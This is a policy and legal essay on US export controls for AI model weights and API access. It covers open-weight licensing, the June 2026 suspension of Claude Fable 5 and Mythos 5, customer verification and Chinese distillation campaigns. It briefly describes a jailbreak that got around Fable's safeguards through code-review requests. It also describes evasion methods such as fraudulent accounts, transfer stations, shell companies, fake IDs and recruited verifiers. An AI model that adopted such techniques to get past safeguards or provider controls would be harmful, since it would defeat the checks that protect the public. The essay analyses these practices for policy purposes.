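By contrast, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be pure speech, which would require the government to meet the most demanding constitutional test. This argument seems too broad. A model's training data may consist largely of speech, but distributing the model doesn't necessarily communicate anything in particular. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a model's outputs are hard to understand as one person's message to another, because its creators may neither foresee nor agree with them. But it does not claim that weights have no First Amendment dimension.

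Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. But they classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, so a government's licensing procedure could face a serious challenge even if the First Amendment doesn't protect the weights.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, and the *Bernstein* panel also applied them. The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court to justify a refusal.

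Existing export law would not meet that standard. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the statute normally used to challenge agency decisions in court, although people can still bring constitutional claims. A licence for publishing weights would need a separate procedure, preferably one written by Congress. Deadlines would cause some difficulty, because testing a new model for dangerous abilities can take weeks and a publisher is entitled to a prompt answer. But using the ordinary export procedure would be worse for the government, because if a court struck it down, the developer could publish the next day and the government could not undo the release by winning on appeal.

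### Control before release

The encryption rules also failed in practice, since versions of the software were soon available worldwide. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, describes this as part of a wider pattern in which export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

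Regulators can control access to model weights only before publication, while few people have the file and the developer knows who they are. A rule can require the developer to secure the weights against theft, limit who receives a copy, or delay release until somebody has tested the model. After publication, regulators can still restrict the chips needed to run the model or the companies that host it.

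Delay is the most defensible of the restrictions before release, because publication can't be undone. A developer that waits six months can use that time to offer the model through an API, see how people misuse it, and let software companies fix the vulnerabilities it finds. But if another developer will publish an equally capable model next month, waiting gains only a month of safety and loses the first developer users. The case for delay is therefore much stronger for a model far more capable than every open one than for a model that only matches them. The Note 2 exclusion was based on the same reasoning.

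Another article in Just Security supports open-weight models partly because most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build a leading model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive proprietary ones. The article argues that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, these groups would build on Chinese models instead and Chinese progress would not slow. This is a strong argument against a ban that covers only American developers, but a much weaker one against withholding a single exceptionally dangerous model, because most universities and start-ups could manage with the previous one.

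Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds to Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in leading models. His worry is understandable, since a company that spends billions on training must compete with hosts that got a similar model for free. Ball also thinks that if open weights dominated, the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and wants a mixture of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely. Neither prediction is a good reason to require an export licence, since any fall in investment caused by open models would happen at home as much as abroad.

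Regulators could place a duty on developers to reduce risk, instead of banning open models or leaving them alone. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be "a terrible idea", but argues that open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk, since their ordinary use, like that of closed models, poses foreseeable risks. The developer of an open model would have to meet most of these requirements before release, because it could not rely on monitoring customers or closing accounts afterwards. It might have to leave dangerous material out of the training data, or show that its safeguards survive a reasonable amount of fine-tuning. The same standard would be harder for an open developer to meet than for a closed one, but this is not unfair, because a developer that publishes its weights gives up the means of correcting a mistake.

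### Restricting Chinese open models

Most of the argument in 2026 has been about models that no American developer controls. The US government can't require a licence before Moonshot publishes in China, and Beijing will largely determine whether the supply of Chinese open models continues. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the speech also called for "security and controllability", and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. A Chinese draft on technology exports, published in October, also deals with weights.

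*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, raises the possibility that the supply of open models will shrink. It links this to AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to use AI without a foreign supplier's permission. Countries that had built on open models could keep using the ones they had downloaded, since nobody could switch those off, but they would fall behind as newer models stayed closed.

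Tech Policy Press reports that some in the US administration suggested it would impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) writes that the debate extended to liability for hosting the models and that sanctions were "on the table". Industry campaigned against a ban, with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others signing a letter. Sharma is also concerned about the models and compares them to Huawei's telecoms equipment, arguing that China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and benefits from the resulting dependency.

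Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open models. Export controls are poorly suited to this because they restrict what leaves the United States, and the concern here is files coming in. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American goods, but Americans could still download Kimi K3. Emergency sanctions can cover imports, but since 1988 Congress has barred the president from using them to regulate "information or informational materials". A court would have to decide whether weights belong in that category, a question close to the one the encryption cases left open.

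Liability for hosting is more practical because it applies to a service that a known company provides. A large cloud company would probably stop offering Kimi K3 as soon as it faced serious penalties. Anyone who had the weights could still run the model on their own machines, including people who wanted it for cyber attacks. The liability would mainly hurt law-abiding businesses that use a hosted copy because it is cheap, and American developers would face less competition.

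Officials would also have to decide when a modified model stops counting as Chinese. An American start-up might train Kimi K3 further and sell the result under its own name. The test in 4E091 was how much computation someone had added, and a model with only a little added counted as equivalent to the open original. Under a ban, the same test would keep most adapted versions illegal, however harmless, but would exempt a developer that could pay for another 2.5 × 10^25 operations. An inspector with both sets of weights could usually tell that one came from the other. If the start-up offered only an API, the inspector would have to get the weights from the company or infer the model's origin from its answers.

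Truth on the Market objects more simply that the conduct at issue was API fraud and chip smuggling. If a Chinese laboratory used false accounts to distil an American model, the provider could have closed them, and if the laboratory trained on smuggled chips, existing law already forbade the shipment. Restricting the finished model punishes neither act directly. It might still deter future fraud or smuggling if the laboratory values access to American customers enough, but a company that gives its weights away has shown that it can do without much of that revenue.

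## Whether an API call is an export

A developer that keeps its weights private can still sell the model's answers worldwide. Export law would cover those sales if answering a request from abroad counted as an export. From 2009 onwards, BIS opinions indicated that it did not. In June 2026, BIS's parent, the Commerce Department, acted as if answering such requests did count, and two of the world's most capable models went offline.

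### What crosses the border

Suppose the model behind the Bergen bakery's ordering assistant runs in Virginia. The assistant's program puts the stock figures and a question into a message, adds an API key (a password that identifies the paying account), then encrypts the message and sends it. A server in Virginia decrypts it, checks the key and splits the text into tokens. The model uses its weights to calculate how likely each token is to come next. The server picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds. The server then sends the finished reply to Bergen.

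At roughly four bytes a token, that reply is 1,200 bytes, about a billionth of a one-terabyte model. The weights stay in the memory of the chips in Virginia throughout.

Some providers also run copies of their models abroad. If this provider served Norway from a data centre in Sweden, it would have exported the weights to Sweden. But that export would have happened once, before the first call, and a rule about transferring weights would cover it.

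The prompt can be an export even when the reply is not. An engineer in Seattle who pastes an unpublished, controlled design into a request to a server in Sweden has sent technology out of the United States. The law would treat emailing the same text to Sweden the same way.

### Three opinions on hosted software

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opinion closest to the case of an API call dates from November 2014. A company had asked about a "cloud-based storefront", where customers use programs on the company's servers without downloading them. BIS answered that the company exports no software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The programs were encryption software on the US control list, and many foreign governments could use them on an American server without the licence the company would need to send them copies. The opinion is therefore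 a good precedent for a hosted model, even if the model is a controlled item.

BIS did say that "there may be export of technology in this context". It gave no example, but a hosted program could return controlled information, such as instructions for making a listed item.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS concluded in a 2011 opinion that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licence for foreign staff who maintain its systems, even if they see controlled technology that customers have stored there. BIS reasoned that the provider is not an exporter and so cannot be a deemed exporter. Export Law Blog objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter, whether or not they export anything in the ordinary sense. The objection seems right, and it would help the government against an AI provider whose only defence was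 that it ships nothing abroad. The government would still have to show that the foreign user received technology or source code.

These opinions and the 2009 opinion on rented computing capacity were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says industry relies on them widely. They never protected providers from other agencies. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of letting a user in Iran use hosted software. This may not export any software, but it exports a service, which can violate Treasury Department sanctions.

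### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

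At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement explicitly included deemed exports, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented one of Anthropic's customers.

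The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS that a company now needs a licence for something that did not previously require one. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in the world, and no earlier one had come close to that scope.

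Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary, and officials gave more than one reason elsewhere. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That is a reason to delay a release for everybody, which export law gives Commerce no general power to do. But an order about foreigners had the same effect because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign.

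Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it found only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one case in which Fable had written code to exploit a flaw. All eight could do the same, including several of Anthropic's own weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat the test, whereas the government has published no technical case. If the result is right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere, at least through this technique.

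### How the restriction ended

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. These were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Fable 5 stayed offline. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and apparently without any such letter.

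On 30 June Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restriction if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

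Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Although the order was written as an export rule, the settlement mostly concerned the model's safety, and none of its reported terms limited who could use Fable 5 by nationality.

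### What Commerce had to show

Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither fit easily. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Norwegians. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies.

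Both powers let Commerce require a licence for an export, re-export or transfer, but neither changes what counts as one. Commerce therefore had to show that the model was an item under the EAR, and that answering a foreign user's request exported, transferred or released it. The sentence Bloomberg quoted uses only the standard terms of export law and doesn't mention access through an API. Anthropic could have argued that it could keep answering requests as long as it didn't send anyone the weights. But it had 90 minutes to decide and faced criminal penalties if it was wrong, so it was unlikely to try.

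The second letter strongly suggests that Commerce meant to cover ordinary use. The partners Commerce approved were American organisations, yet Lutnick also exempted deemed exports to their foreign employees. That exemption would have been largely unnecessary if using a hosted model released nothing.

### The model as an item

The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an item. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and BIS had already listed some under 4E091, though it was not enforcing that entry.

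It is less clear what it would mean to control a model apart from its weights and code. Mayer Brown believes the June letter would be the first time Commerce had done so. Under the Act, technology has to be necessary for another item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but that wording goes back at least to 1996, long before anyone sold access to a language model.

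Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests a possible defence for Anthropic under section 734.7, which takes published software outside the EAR. Fable 5 was very widely available in the sense that it had hundreds of millions of potential users. But the defence seems weak, because nobody outside Anthropic and its hosting partners could obtain the weights, let alone pass them on freely. It would also undermine Anthropic's better argument, that API users never receive the model, which is hard to reconcile with a claim to have distributed the model to the public through an API.

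Even if the model is an item, the provider does not necessarily export it with each reply. Accelerators and the encryption software in the 2014 opinion were both items, but BIS did not treat remote use of either as an export. A control on weights would limit where Anthropic could store copies and which of its employees could handle them, but it would not affect the bakery, which only uses the model through the API. Rozenshtein points out that the limit on employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

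### Possible access as release

Commerce could argue instead that letting foreigners use the model releases the technology in it. After all, a site visit can be a release.

But the visitor has to learn something controlled. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable user sees the answer, but not the weights, the network's design or the source code. An API key doesn't change this, since it gives access to an account and cannot unlock a copy of the model.

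The government would probably reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the API's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this, so it would be awkward for Anthropic to argue that API access gives away nothing valuable.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can, with enough effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. The possibility of laborious extraction is therefore apparently not enough to count as a release. The analogy is useful for foreigners inside the United States but not for users abroad, because sending them object code is an ordinary export of software. For those users, the 2014 opinion is the better answer, since the hosted program never leaves the server.

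Distillation is also a poor reason to treat each call as an export. Copying an ability takes many thousands of answers and a separate training run, which produces a new set of weights. A single answer contributes practically nothing. If Commerce is worried about distillation, it needs a rule about large-scale collection of answers, which would affect very few foreign customers.

### Foreign users inside the United States

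The order applied in two ways, by destination and by nationality. If using Fable 5 counted as exporting or releasing it, these users would have been in the following positions:

| User | Location | Would Anthropic have needed a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Seattle | No |
| Canadian with US permanent residence | Seattle | No |
| Canadian on a temporary work visa | Seattle | Yes, for a deemed export |
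| Canadian | Toronto | Yes, for an export |
| US citizen on holiday | Toronto | Yes, because of the destination |

Anthropic could have estimated most users' locations from their network addresses and blocked those abroad, although people can disguise their location. But it couldn't have identified the Canadian in Seattle this way, because a network address doesn't show citizenship. American customers therefore lost the models mainly because the order included deemed exports.

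Foreigners in the United States were also legally difficult for the government to reach. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, so sending anything else to a foreigner in Seattle isn't enough. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that if a hosted model's answer releases neither, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreigners' access within the United States.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American business. He thought these powers could probably be used to regulate API access, but he had not seen the letter and could not tell how Commerce had done it.

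A deemed export to a Canadian normally needs a licence much less often than one to a Chinese citizen. Commerce removed that distinction by requiring a licence for every destination.

### Answers that contain controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves qualify as technology under the EAR's broad definition, such as information needed to develop tools for a cyber attack. The user plainly receives the answer, so this theory avoids the question of whether access to the model is a release because it reveals what is inside.

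This theory is sound for some answers. Suppose a customer in Shenzhen asks a hosted model how to adjust the process for making a controlled semiconductor material, and the reply contains the exact temperatures and timings. If an American engineer would have needed a licence to email those instructions to Shenzhen, the fact that a model wrote them is not a good reason to exempt them. The theory also fits the remark in the 2014 opinion that hosted software may export technology even when it exports no software.

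A model's answer would have to meet several conditions to need an export licence. It must contain specific information required for a controlled item, not just general science. The information must not already be public, since the EAR doesn't cover published technology. The technology must also need a licence for that destination, user or purpose. The bakery's flour order fails the first condition, as do translations, essays and most computer code. Much of what a model can output about sensitive subjects fails the second, because it comes from public text.

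Cybersecurity is unusual because a capable model can find software flaws that nobody has published. The US control list already has an entry for technology to develop "intrusion software", roughly programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. But the entry exempts reporting flaws to those responsible for fixing them. An answer that tells a company about a flaw in its own code would probably be exempt, but the same answer given to an attacker might not be, and the provider often cannot tell which of them is asking.

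The theory still doesn't justify the June order. Lutnick required a licence for the models rather than for a class of answers, and he named no controlled items that the answers might help someone build. Most of the answers did not exist yet, so the Harvard Law Review essay treats a ban on all use as another attempt to control potential access. Rozenshtein argues that to defend the ban, Commerce would have to call it a precaution and show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were too weak.

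### The government's best case

The best defence of the order combines the theory about outputs with the need for speed. The government had evidence that someone could bypass the safeguards of a model with exceptional cyber abilities. Neither Anthropic nor the government could list every dangerous answer in advance, and an answer cannot be recalled once it reaches a hostile intelligence service. Writing as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless calls a fast and sweeping suspension the conservative move, since officials can stop the deemed export first and decide the technical questions later. Mayer Brown is sceptical of the order's legal basis but accepts that what is publicly known about the models' offensive abilities gives some factual support to the military-intelligence finding.

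The government could also argue that the BIS opinions concerned a different kind of product. An ordinary hosted program returns the customer's own data in another form, whereas a language model, like a consultant, can supply technical knowledge the customer never had. BIS noted in 2009 that giving users instructions or consulting advice can transfer controlled technology. These points are a good argument for revising the opinions. But BIS had in mind advice on how to use the computing service, and a consultant doesn't need a licence for every foreign client just because one of them might ask about a weapon.

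A short suspension while officials examined the jailbreak is much easier to defend than a permanent rule. Even then, Commerce could have limited the order to users in the countries that section 744.22 names, or to cybersecurity requests. Anthropic might still have had to shut down for a day or two to work out how to comply, but the restriction would have been somewhat related to the danger.

Congress's actions also count against the broad theory. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both point to the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS lacks authority over remote access. This evidence is inconclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has. The November rule on data centres is further evidence against the theory, because it regulates rented computing by controlling the chip, which would be a roundabout method if remote use were already an export.

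Treasury's sanctions powers can cover services directly, so using them to restrict API calls would avoid the dispute over what counts as an export. Treasury's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services. But the exception for informational materials, which could obstruct a ban on Chinese open models, arguably covers a model's answers too, so the government would face a dispute over free expression instead.

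### A lawsuit without a ruling

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the court did not rule on whether an API call can be an export.

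Commerce didn't settle the question either. In the 30 June letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export the two models. He withdrew the requirement without conceding that ordinary use was never an export. Other providers have to allow for getting a similar letter. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the first letter, any company might need a licence if its foreign customers receive AI outputs remotely or its foreign employees maintain its AI systems.

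Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for the models it is worried about, using 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Developers would then know in advance whether a model was covered, and all would face the same standard. Customers would still not know whether they needed a licence to use such a model remotely. BIS would have to address that separately, either by revising its opinions through a public rule or by waiting for Congress to give it authority over access.

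## What an API provider can check

An API provider can turn a customer away whether or not export law requires it to. The model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can ask who the customer is, limit and record requests, and close the account. It can also change the model for everyone at once. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls.

These powers depend on what the provider knows about its customers. It can check the account, the payment, the location, the company's ownership and the person's nationality, listed roughly from least to most difficult for both the provider and the customer.

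### From an email address to a passport

Opening an account usually takes an email address and perhaps a phone number. This costs both sides almost nothing, but it proves only that somebody can receive messages there. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a Chinese grey market whose members register accounts in bulk and supply foreign phone numbers to confirm them. Thieves also steal API keys from genuine customers, and checking those customers more carefully would not help.

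The bank that issues a payment card has usually checked the cardholder's name. The provider has to collect payment anyway, so this check also adds little work. It fails with stolen cards and with virtual cards that reveal little about who is paying. Cards may be more useful for connecting accounts than for identifying people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods among the signs that a set of accounts was working together for DeepSeek.

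A provider can also easily check a connection's network address, which shows roughly where the connection comes from. But resellers known as transfer stations take requests from people in China and forward them from elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

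Ownership matters when the customer is a company. For a business check, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for the company's legal name, address and registration number, and its representative's identity document. A registration number shows that the company exists, but finding out who controls it may require tracing holding companies through several countries' registers, and the owner may have hidden the connection. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company, with no obvious link to itself, that resold access to American models.

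Checking nationality requires an official document. Anthropic requires identity checks only in some cases. It accepts physical government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about what else might happen to their data. Even a genuine document may not establish the user's legal status. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which often don't show citizenship, and a Canadian passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States. The June order depended on this check, which is the hardest to make.

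People also evade identity checks. Uren reports that grey-market operators produce fake documents and, when those fail, send agents to low-income countries to recruit real people who will complete the check in person. Somebody else then uses an account that was verified with authentic documents.

All these checks concern the account holder, who may not be the user. The bakery in Bergen, for example, uses the model through an account held by the software company that built its assistant. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require prior approval for any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models. A product that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need approval on that ground. This distinction seems sensible, since a reseller's customers can ask the model for anything, while the bakery can use it for little except ordering flour.

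### Restrictions by country and owner

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have different policies on Chinese-owned companies outside mainland China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. When the rule came out in September 2025, an executive put its cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

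Suppose a group in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a customer. The group controls both companies, although its indirect stake in the customer is only 36 per cent. Anthropic's rule also covers companies whose ownership structure puts them under control from a country such as China, so Anthropic would presumably refuse this customer if it knew about the group.

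OpenAI and Google sell AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times investigation reported in Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies for alleged ties to the Chinese military, but the listing doesn't make these sales illegal. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, describes both companies' policies. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but it serves Chinese-owned companies in places where it can monitor them for distillation. Google serves Singapore and Hong Kong on terms that forbid distillation, and acknowledges that restrictions based on geography alone are easy to evade.

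Neither excluding customers nor monitoring them has worked perfectly. Alibaba is barred from Anthropic's models, but Anthropic says people affiliated with Alibaba used them through thousands of false accounts. OpenAI cut off API users linked to Alibaba in June 2026 because it suspected distillation. OpenAI knew which customer it was cutting off, which is an argument for admitting such customers openly and monitoring them. But a company with an honest account can also run false ones, and the reports of OpenAI's action don't include the number of exchanges, so it is hard to say which policy allows more distillation.

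### Vetted access

Some of the most capable models are available only to approved users. In late June 2026 these included Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026). OpenAI also grants exceptions to some of its usage rules case by case. It considers who the partner is, what they want to do, and what safeguards and commitments they offer. Each exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions.

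This resembles a licence for a chip shipment, except that the provider can monitor use afterwards and end access. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. This is consistent with vetting being effective, but the companies concerned may simply have found the public models good enough. Vetting each applicant takes time, and is likely to favour large organisations that officials and developers already know.

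### How answers add up

In distillation, a company sends many tasks to a capable "teacher" model, discards the poor answers and trains its own "student" model to reproduce the rest. The company never obtains the teacher's weights, and the student can have a completely different design. The company can also have the teacher grade the student's work and use the grades to guide reinforcement learning.

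The most useful answers include the teacher model's reasoning, because the student model can then learn the method as well as the result, so providers often hide the full reasoning. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, but it found that several laboratories had recovered some of the original.

Published counts of exchanges allow a rough estimate of how much text a campaign collects. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. It doesn't give their length, but NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) refers to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests something like a thousand tokens each:

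1.5 × 10^8 exchanges × 1,000 tokens = 1.5 × 10^11 tokens

At four bytes a token, 150 billion tokens is 600 gigabytes of text. The weakest part of the estimate is the assumed length of 1,000 tokens per exchange. At 300 tokens per exchange, the total would be 45 billion tokens, and at 5,000 it would be 750 billion.

Even 150 billion tokens is only about 1 per cent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Training a model of that size on the collected text once would take

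6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Under the earlier assumptions about rented chips, 190 GB300s could do this in about three weeks, and a rental of that size is just under the limit in the November rule. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. The controls would do little to limit this step, but building the student model beforehand, or improving it through reinforcement learning, can take far more computation.

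### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US lawmakers that Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The figures in Anthropic's September report are mostly larger and cover more companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Fraudulent accounts |
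|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | over 1,500 |

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably connected to the Chinese army, submitted surveillance footage of a single person for analysis. A provider can therefore learn a great deal from its logs about people who have never heard of it, even when the name on the account is false.

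The joint advisory from the three US agencies, also published in September, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It said these companies had collected outputs from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of their AI development. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) calls the accusations "sweeping".

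Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek collected the data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also says the data helped to train R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The dates may be wrong, or the agencies may have combined several generations of DeepSeek's models.

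The evidence that large campaigns took place is much better than the evidence of how much they mattered. Anthropic traced some of the February accounts through technical records that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But a company can collect millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to its own work, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

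### How much ability transfers

The clearest public measurement of distillation comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a student with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1. The student scored 72.6 per cent on a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The same starting model scored only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. A fairly small set of good answers can therefore transfer most of a teacher's skill at one kind of task, although a mathematics contest is a favourable case because a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

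Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected, though it gives no test scores. It also found that a distilled student model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning is useful for nearly everything. If that is right, a provider can't prevent the transfer just by refusing dangerous questions. The student also doesn't inherit the provider's safeguards, and OpenAI cites this as a reason for its own restrictions.

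### When distillation looks like ordinary use

Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is common and often welcome. Developers distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and both Anthropic and the US agencies call the method legitimate. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. Fortune (2026), reporting on the February accusations, asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

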